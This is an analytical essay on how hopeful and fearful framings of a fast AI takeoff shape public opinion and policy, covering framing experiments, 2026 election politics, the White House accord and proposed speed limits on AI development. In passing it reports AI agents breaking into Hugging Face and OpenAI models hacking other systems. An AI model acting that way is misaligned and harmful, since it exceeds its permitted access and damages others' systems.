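Distrust of this kind turned up in focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard. Catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to them. Many participants also did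 not believe a hopeful script's promises about health, long life, food and the economy.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and gives no sample sizes, so its report is better evidence of how people reasoned than of how many changed their minds. It also treated the hopeful script as the opposition's case, and that script may not have made the strongest argument for hope.

Pollsters can test a message alone by hiding who said it, though outside a survey people usually know who is talking. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies showed voters quotes from Altman and other public figures without naming them.

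### Rewording a forecast and changing its emphasis

Writers can frame a forecast by wording the same facts differently or by choosing which facts to stress. For example, a forecast might be that AI will take about a year to go from human level to superintelligence, with a 90% chance that people keep control and gain cures for most major diseases, and a 10% chance that they permanently lose control.

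| | Hopeful version | Fearful version |
|---|---|---|
| **Same facts, different words** | There is a 90% chance that people will keep control of AI. | There is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI. |
| **Different facts stressed** | Within a year of matching us, AI could be curing most major diseases. | Within a year of matching us, AI could be beyond anyone's power to correct. |

The two sentences about probability are equivalent, but readers often react to them differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a certain result and a gamble in response to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain result was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. Only 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same outcome.

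The sentences about cures and correction each leave out what the other mentions, so they are not equivalent. A reader who becomes more cautious after reading about loss of control for the first time may be responding sensibly to new information, but has seen only half of the forecast. Most hopeful and fearful writing about a fast takeoff frames it this way, by emphasis.

Many changes in wording make no difference to opinion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects what readers think of it. The study was a framing experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different presentations of one subject and compares their answers. 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version mentioned how AI models "think and make the decisions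 they do", while the other mentioned only the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

The language made little difference. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on twelve of thirteen measures, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the thirteenth.

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control. The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks because the questions before and after were different, and the later ones may have led people to express more doubt. The question about society was the same both times.

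Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but they compared readers' answers after the alarming articles only with the same readers' earlier answers. Their finding also concerns only one kind of rewording, so it may not apply to a choice between "90% safe" and "10% fatal".

### Experiments with hopeful and fearful messages

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of AI framing that used single sentences in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults. Some read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and others read both sentences or neither.

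On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read the fearful one averaged 2.41. People who read neither averaged 2.50, and those who read both averaged 2.55. Only the difference between the hopeful and fearful groups was statistically significant. The results are consistent with rival frames cancelling out, but the effects were too small to test this properly.

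Pictures alone made no clear difference, but they did when combined with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence appeared with images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the fearful sentence appeared with images of the murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with longer messages, conducted in October and November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Each participant read either a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity, new jobs, and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced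 one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with no statement.

| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign a petition about AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

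The large change in people's reasons fits the theory well. The pessimistic statement brought jobs to mind, and many more people then mentioned job losses in their answers. It had a smaller effect on whether people wanted politicians to act, perhaps because 64% of those who read no statement already wanted them to.

The statement giving both sides raised demand for intervention about 60% as much as the pessimistic one. This may mean that bad news affects opinion more than good news. But the politician who gave both sides also promised two kinds of intervention, which could have made intervention sound normal.

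The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement increased concern about jobs mostly among optimists. If existing opinions protected people from framing, these groups should have changed their views the least. One explanation is that they had the most room to change, since people already worried about jobs could not easily become much more worried. Another is that few of them held their opinions firmly. Only 24% of the people who read no statement knew that chatbots work by prediction.

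When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. If the groups were about equal in size, this follow-up would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2.6. An American election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other things to think about. Still, one statement by one politician is very little exposure. Someone who hears the same frame every week for a year might respond quite differently, but none of these experiments tested that.

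### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics say extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain.

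One group of participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

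The extinction headlines made people rate AI as modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

If warnings about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment it rose slightly, by 0.18 points on the question about what AI is capable of. The second experiment produced the only result that favours the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a small change in the other direction, which could easily have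 been due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence on what critics have most reason to fear, which is that extinction warnings distract legislatures and newspapers. A participant can give both kinds of harm high ratings, but a legislature has time for only a few bills and a newspaper has one front page, so extinction warnings could crowd out other subjects there without changing anybody's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions straight after people read the headlines, so it is unclear how long even the modest increase in concern lasted.

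### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard to about 180 people about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

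Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This would be consistent with familiar arguments having less effect, but a sample of ten is too small to show much about experts.

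The survey shows that answers changed during the evening, but it can't show that the arguments changed them. That would require knowing how similar people would have answered after an evening without those arguments. Participants may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though they answered anonymously. Spending an hour on a frightening subject might also raise people's estimates, whatever anyone said about it. In addition, 40 people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the answers of the remaining 89 would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

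A control group would have dealt with most of these problems. The organisers could have randomly sent half the audience to an equally gloomy talk on another subject, then asked everyone the same questions about AI. If Soares's listeners had raised their estimates and the others had not, his arguments would be the likely cause.

Even then, the result would apply mainly to people who choose to spend an evening on this subject. Before Soares spoke, the typical audience member put the risk at 40% to 60%, while the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

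### What fear does to action

Fear does not always lead people to act. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign, but only about 3% went to the website and signed it.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found a similar gap between opinion and action in two experiments with 14,779 people. Chatbots tried to change people's opinions and to get them to act, for example by signing real petitions or giving money to charity. They had sizable effects on actions, but their effects on opinions did not predict their effects on actions. Giving people information helped change their opinions, but there was no sign that it helped change what they did. So campaigners can't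 use an experiment that measures only concern about AI to work out which message will get people to sign a petition.

In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans groups of four messages and asked which message in each group was most likely, and which least likely, to make them do something, such as contact a representative. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children also did well, and extinction came last.

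Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. But the ranking shows only which messages people prefer. The extinction message could come last and still persuade some people who would otherwise do nothing. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The ranking also predates the Hugging Face break-in, which seems to have made the danger more believable.

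To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues point to research in which people avoid or reject messages that remind them of death. Research on frightening messages in general is more encouraging. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined experiments, many of them on health, with about 27,000 participants in total. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and the review found no conditions in which they reliably backfired.

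Climate change is a closer analogy, since no individual can solve it. For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best one for each outcome was different:

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% |
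| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort on a dull task that paid for real trees | None | None |

Several interventions even reduced the effort people put into planting trees. Frightening messages about AI might likewise spread quickly online but do little to persuade people to do things that take time, such as attending meetings or writing to a representative.

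Both analogies are limited because an ordinary person can do almost nothing alone about the speed of a takeoff, whereas a smoker who is afraid of cancer can stop smoking and someone worried about the climate can fly less. If people respond to fear best when they can see a remedy, a message that AI might kill everyone within a year of reaching human level needs to include a specific measure people can ask for. Engagious found some support for this, since conservatives preferred particular measures, such as an emergency "kill switch", to the general idea of more regulation.

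### Separating speed from outcome

Most of these messages varied whether AI would turn out well or badly. The closest experiment to a test of speed varied when AI would arrive. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, some of whom read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, and did not increase support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern compared with reading none, but did not change views on policy.

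UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the dates tested, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss compared with no forecast. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim that AI would replace them within two years. If so, a more urgent message can fail because it is less believable.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that people usually underestimate exponential growth, so a story of a fast takeoff in which AI improves a thousandfold in a year may feel unrealistic even to someone who can follow each step. A personal story might make a takeoff feel more real than a predicted date would. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised stories about cuts to American science funding, including one in which the participant waits fourteen months to see a specialist. The stories made distant risks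 feel closer, but they described a familiar kind of trouble, and few people have experienced anything like a takeoff.

However, a timeline differs from a takeoff speed, and all of Menon and Zhang's forecasts were about job losses. None of the experiments described here varied takeoff speed separately from whether the outcome was good or bad, and no other study that does so has been found. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of people's reaction to a story like *AI 2027* is to the speed and how much is to the deaths.

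A two-by-two experiment could separate them. Researchers would randomly give each participant one of four stories, kept as similar as possible in length and style.

| | People keep control, and AI cures most major diseases | People permanently lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff lasts one year** | Human-level AI in 2032, superintelligence in 2033 | Human-level AI in 2032, superintelligence in 2033 |
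| **Takeoff lasts ten years** | Human-level AI in 2032, superintelligence in 2042 | Human-level AI in 2032, superintelligence in 2042 |

Suppose that support for pacing was 50% after both good stories, 60% after the slow bad story and 75% after the fast bad one. Speed would then have raised support by 15 points when things went badly and not at all when they went well. An experiment that compared only the slow good story with the fast bad one would find a 25-point gap but couldn't show how much of it came from speed and how much from outcome.

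In these stories, the fast takeoff also brings the cures nine years sooner, so someone who preferred it might want early cures and have no opinion about speed. Researchers can't change the time between human-level AI and superintelligence without moving at least one of the dates, but they could give a second set of participants stories in which superintelligence always arrives in 2042 and human-level AI arrives in either 2032 or 2041. If both groups reacted to speed in the same way, the dates would probably not be the reason.

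After reading, participants would say when they want human-level AI to arrive, how long they want the takeoff to last, and whether they would support pacing if it delayed new medicines. They would also estimate the probability of catastrophe as a number. To measure action, researchers could let participants sign real petitions for or against pacing and divide a small bonus between a medical charity and an AI safety group.

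Researchers would need to check not only that people had noticed the speed but also that they had believed the story. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants judged positive articles about working with robots more favourably than negative ones. This shows that they noticed the slant, but not that they changed their minds about robots. A fifth group that read about something unrelated to AI would show whether the stories changed people's opinions, and in which direction.

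The experiment would need about 3,100 people across the four stories to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of speed on support for pacing, averaged over good and bad outcomes. It would need about 12,500 to detect whether the effect of speed differs by five points between good and bad outcomes. A follow-up two months later would need similar numbers at the start, because Battiston and colleagues' follow-up included only about a quarter of their original participants.

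## What public opinion changes

A message may raise support for pacing by five points without changing AI development. For that support to affect development, people who want AI to slow down have to care enough to vote or organise over it. Politicians or companies then have to respond in a way that changes how developers train and use their models.

A majority can lose an election over AI if it cares less about the issue than its opponents do. Suppose that 60,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want AI to slow down and 40,000 do not. If 2% of those who want a slowdown and 5% of those who don't would switch candidates over it, a candidate who promises a slowdown gains 1,200 votes and loses 2,000. Organisers also lose supporters who say they will act but don't. In Battiston and colleagues' study, far more participants said they would sign a petition than signed it.

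### Fear of AI and everyday use

About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, although most adults think AI is developing too fast. Using a chatbot is only weak evidence that someone's fear of AI is insincere, because giving it up would mean losing a useful tool without measurably slowing AI development. People can reasonably keep using AI and still want limits that apply to every developer, just as a driver can want a lower speed limit without slowing down alone.

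Companies escape one kind of pressure from public opinion, because customers who fear AI pay as much for it as customers who are enthusiastic about it. Investors may react sooner than customers. Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, two days after the midterm elections, partly because of concern that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Investors also feared that the huge spending on AI would not pay off.

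### Data centres and the midterm elections

People can do little about a takeoff, but they can oppose a data centre near their home. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races in November. Two days after the vote, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said his priorities would include protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres.

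It is unclear how much of this anger is about AI itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls hostility to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". Anthropic has promised to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause. If Amodei is right, people will keep opposing data centres even where companies cover the full increase, but if people mainly object to higher bills, the opposition there will fade.

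Either way, data-centre politics is only loosely connected to takeoff speed. A law that made companies pay for their electricity would satisfy many of these voters without slowing AI research. Even a ban on new data centres might not prevent a takeoff driven by better software.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, counts at least seven Senate seats taken from Republicans. He reads the result mainly as a rejection of Trump, though he thinks the issue of data centres also won the Democrats votes. The cost of living was a central theme of the campaign, and a voter who chose a Democrat because of grocery prices also helped a party that plans to regulate AI. AI may therefore have had far less effect on the election than the election had on the prospects for AI laws.

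The election results of industry spending also need careful interpretation. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those funded by crypto and AI companies spent a total of $250 million, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their overall record of wins is no better guide to their influence, because they won every race that was never in doubt, as White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

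Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, and the super PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, failed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, the campaign group rather than the polling firm, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But many Republicans without AI money also lost, so showing that voters punished the industry would require comparing the Republicans it backed with similar ones it did not. The results do show that $250 million did not protect the industry's candidates from a landslide, which may make other politicians less afraid to oppose the industry.

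Better evidence of public influence comes from before the vote. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed their tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties. The people trying to win those races evidently thought voters' dislike of AI mattered.

### What politicians have done

On September 29 Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it some legal force.

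This was still a concession from a president who had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown less than three weeks earlier, though a small one, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators. Trump also backed more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026) and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His government did, however, take steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

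American states have gone further than Congress. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that make AI developers disclose more about their safety practices, and Illinois followed in early 2026. Disclosure helps outsiders see what companies are doing, but it does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework that accompanied Amodei's essay of the same name, opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong as the framework.

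The new Congress meets in January. Claims Journal reports that Democrats plan bills to require independent tests of advanced AI and clarify when companies are liable for the harm it does. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Van Hollen made similar proposals while challenging Schumer for the party's leadership in the Senate. Van Hollen needs his colleagues' votes, so he would be unlikely to campaign on AI if he thought their voters disliked or ignored the subject.

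Rainey (2026), in *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*, reports that Schumer plans to take up AI regulation later in 2027, after spending the first hundred days on bills about the minimum wage, health care, tariffs and the war with Iran. AI is at the top of a list of subjects that need longer negotiation. The delay may produce a better law. But if AI research keeps accelerating, a bill that Democrats draft in January could be out of date by the time the Senate votes on it.

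Trump could also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes. NBC projected at least 258 Democratic seats, so the party might need as many as 32 Republicans there and would need others in the Senate. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, thinks a bipartisan law is possible but unlikely. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, is more hopeful. He points out that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress has to pass every year, and that a crisis might overcome the president's opposition. Committees can also make AI executives testify under oath without Trump's approval.

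### Amodei's speed limit

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out most of the details. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and that states could still pass stricter ones. Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily.

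| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
| Testing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block release, internal use or training | Paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better |
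| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders roughly equal to an employee's | Given evaluators this access |
| Speed limit | A wait, which Amodei suggests should be 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model helps to build the next one | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Limits on models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities | Delayed training its next model from November to January at the earliest |

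The speed limit is the proposal most relevant to a fast takeoff. Suppose that going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes ten generations of models, and that AI can produce each one in 30 days. The takeoff would then last about ten months. Waiting Anthropic's 14 days after each generation would extend it to a little over 14 months, a 60-day wait to about two and a half years, and a 90-day wait to more than three years. The rule has a smaller proportional effect when AI research is slower. If each generation took a year to build, even a 90-day wait would lengthen the takeoff by only about 25%.

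In practice the rule would probably achieve less than this, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait. It could also make many improvements that are each too small to trigger the rule. But Anthropic lets a new model work on safety and security during the wait, which gives that work a short head start, and a law could require the same.

China is a harder problem because, in the example, waits of 60 to 90 days add about 20 to 30 months, while Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. He would protect the lead by blocking sales of advanced chips to China and guarding companies' models and methods against theft. In September he argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). That is true only if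 his controls slow China by a similar amount or China agrees to its own limit.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), he says that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 14 days with the 60 to 90 he recommends, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. The gap supports his claim that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves.

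The proposals had not produced a law a week later, when Schumer announced his timetable. Anthropic's own delay did change development, though the change is small and reversible. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that a company can slow down without frightening its shareholders.

### Which of these changes did public concern cause?

Public opinion about speed was almost the same in YouGov's May and October polls, before and after politicians started to respond. The accord, the Democrats' plans and Anthropic's delay all came after July. A constant level of concern cannot by itself explain why so much happened then and so little before.

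Several other things did change. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, company employees asked for a way to slow down, and the Democrats won an election. Worried people may also have begun to care more, which a survey question about speed would not measure. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the break-in and the acceleration of AI research. The same events alarmed the public, so public alarm could have risen before Anthropic's delay without causing it.

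Public concern probably had more effect on politicians than on developers. It gave Democrats a reason to promise AI laws and super PACs a reason to change tactics. It may also partly explain why Trump wanted an accord, though the six companies that signed it had their own reasons, including a shared interest in avoiding stricter rules.

### Does alarm bring regulation or a backlash?

The autumn of 2026 is the best evidence that alarm leads to regulation, or at least promises of it. Within three months of warnings from insiders, a president hostile to AI rules had accepted a voluntary agreement and the incoming majority party had planned binding rules. The best evidence against this is that Congress passed nothing during a long period of high concern. The 2023 open letter calling for an immediate pause did not lead to one. Warnings seem to work better after an incident people can point to,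 and when they include a specific request.

Amodei's claim that sensational warnings provoked a backlash in 2023 and 2024 fits the timing, and people do attack those who give warnings. Amodei says Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman". But Amodei's June essay offers a simpler explanation, that AI seemed a fairly ordinary technology to anyone who looked only at what it could do in those years, so it was hard to persuade policymakers to do more than leave it alone. Policymakers might have left AI alone even if every warning had been calm.

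Polls don't settle whether alarming messages about AI backfire, since concern fell in Gallup's polls between 2023 and 2025 but rose in Pew's over a longer period. In experiments, frightening messages rarely backfire, but these measure how readers respond, not how a rival politician or a company might. In September 2026, alarm led Trump first to dismiss the danger and then to hold a ceremony about safety. Amodei's advice to avoid sensational language is still sensible, because someone who predicts disaster by a certain date loses credibility if it doesn't happen.

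### Does talk of power feed the race?

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rudolf and Florence warn that people who write only about catastrophe may help to bring it about. They compare this to the myth of Oedipus, whose father made a prophecy come true by trying to escape it. Their best example is Altman, who has said that he became interested in AI through Yudkowsky. If that is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped to recruit the head of a company that is now racing to build what Yudkowsky feared.

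When few people took the idea seriously, one recruit could make a large difference. Warnings probably add less now, because anyone can see how much money AI companies make. Governments are a different case. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's June essay as presenting AI as a strategic weapon. Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the White House now has a Super Intelligence Force. RealClearPolitics' *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers* (2026) lists an opinion piece whose title argues that the force "Should Be Used To Win". But the United States and China would compete over a valuable technology whatever anyone called it.

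Talk of power can also lead to restraint, depending on whether people think they could control what they build. Suppose a government is sure that it would win a race, and values winning at 10, a reliable agreement to go slowly at 5, and a catastrophe at −100. If *p* is the chance that racing causes a catastrophe, racing is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*,

which is more than 5 only if *p* is below about 4.5%. A speech about the power that AI gives its owner raises the 10 and makes racing more attractive. A speech about losing control raises *p* and has the opposite effect. Nuclear weapons produced both an arms race and treaties to limit it. In June Anthropic pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for slowing AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

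Rudolf and Florence also raise the possibility that AI models might learn to behave like the dangerous machines in the texts they train on, but offer no evidence for this. If it happened, developers could deal with it by choosing training texts more carefully, which would be easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the danger.

### Does reassurance reduce preparation?

The White House accord is a good test of reassurance, because Basu summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated the matter as settled, saying that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. This suggests that confidence can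 lead the people best placed to prepare to do less.

The public was harder to reassure. Most voters in an October Reuters poll still thought the government was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and the Democrats did not drop their plans. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, an optimistic statement also did little to lower demand for political action.

Hopelessness can also stop people preparing. People who think disaster is certain have no reason to pay for safety research or campaign for a law. Amodei objects to comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers and governments can change that chance. This kind of hope encourages people to act, whereas telling them that someone else has solved the problem discourages them.

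### Choosing a frame for its effect

Nobody can mention everything, so every speaker has to choose a frame. A doctor who looks for the clearest way to explain an operation is thinking about how the explanation will affect the patient, and few people would object to that. People would object if the doctor left out a serious risk for fear that the patient would refuse the operation. A reasonable test is whether listeners would feel misled if they later learned what the speaker left out and why.

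Rudolf and Florence's essay passes this test. It is almost entirely about AI's benefits, but they tell readers so and add that the plausible risks include human extinction. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs, because that message polls better, is a harder case. Everything the campaigner says about jobs may be true, but someone who signs up to protect jobs has not agreed to limits on AI research, and may feel used on discovering that these were the aim. The campaigner could avoid this by still talking mostly about jobs but also admitting the fear of extinction.

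Trump's new terminology is worse, because if officials call every chatbot "Super Intelligence", people will find it harder to tell what AI can already do from what it might do after a takeoff. A government also has less excuse than a campaigner for confusing people, since it is supposed to inform even citizens who disagree with it.

Both sides of the debate can argue that the stakes justify a slanted message. People who fear extinction can say that survival matters more than honesty, since lowering the chance of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. People who want AI sooner can say that each year of delay lets tens of millions die. But if both sides slant their messages, listeners will have good reason to believe neither, even when one is right. Speakers may also be mistaken about the danger or how to prevent it, and an audience that has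 heard only half the evidence cannot correct them. And if Häggström is right that humanity should consent to the risk, people who have heard a slanted account cannot give informed consent.

An accurate account would keep the date, the speed and the outcome apart. It would say what each benefit depends on, who might bear the harm, and how uncertain the estimates are. A short version might read:

> AI could go from human level to superintelligence within a year, though nobody knows whether it will. If people kept control, it might find cures for diseases that kill tens of millions a year, but patients would have to wait for trials and treatment. People might instead lose control permanently, which some experts think is very unlikely and others think is nearly certain. Slowing down could give researchers time to reduce the danger, but more people would die before any cures arrived.

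All of that is too long for most headlines. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether their planes arrive on time and don't crash. The comparison is short and mentions both benefit and risk, but a writer who uses it should add that humanity might not survive a superintelligence's first major failure.
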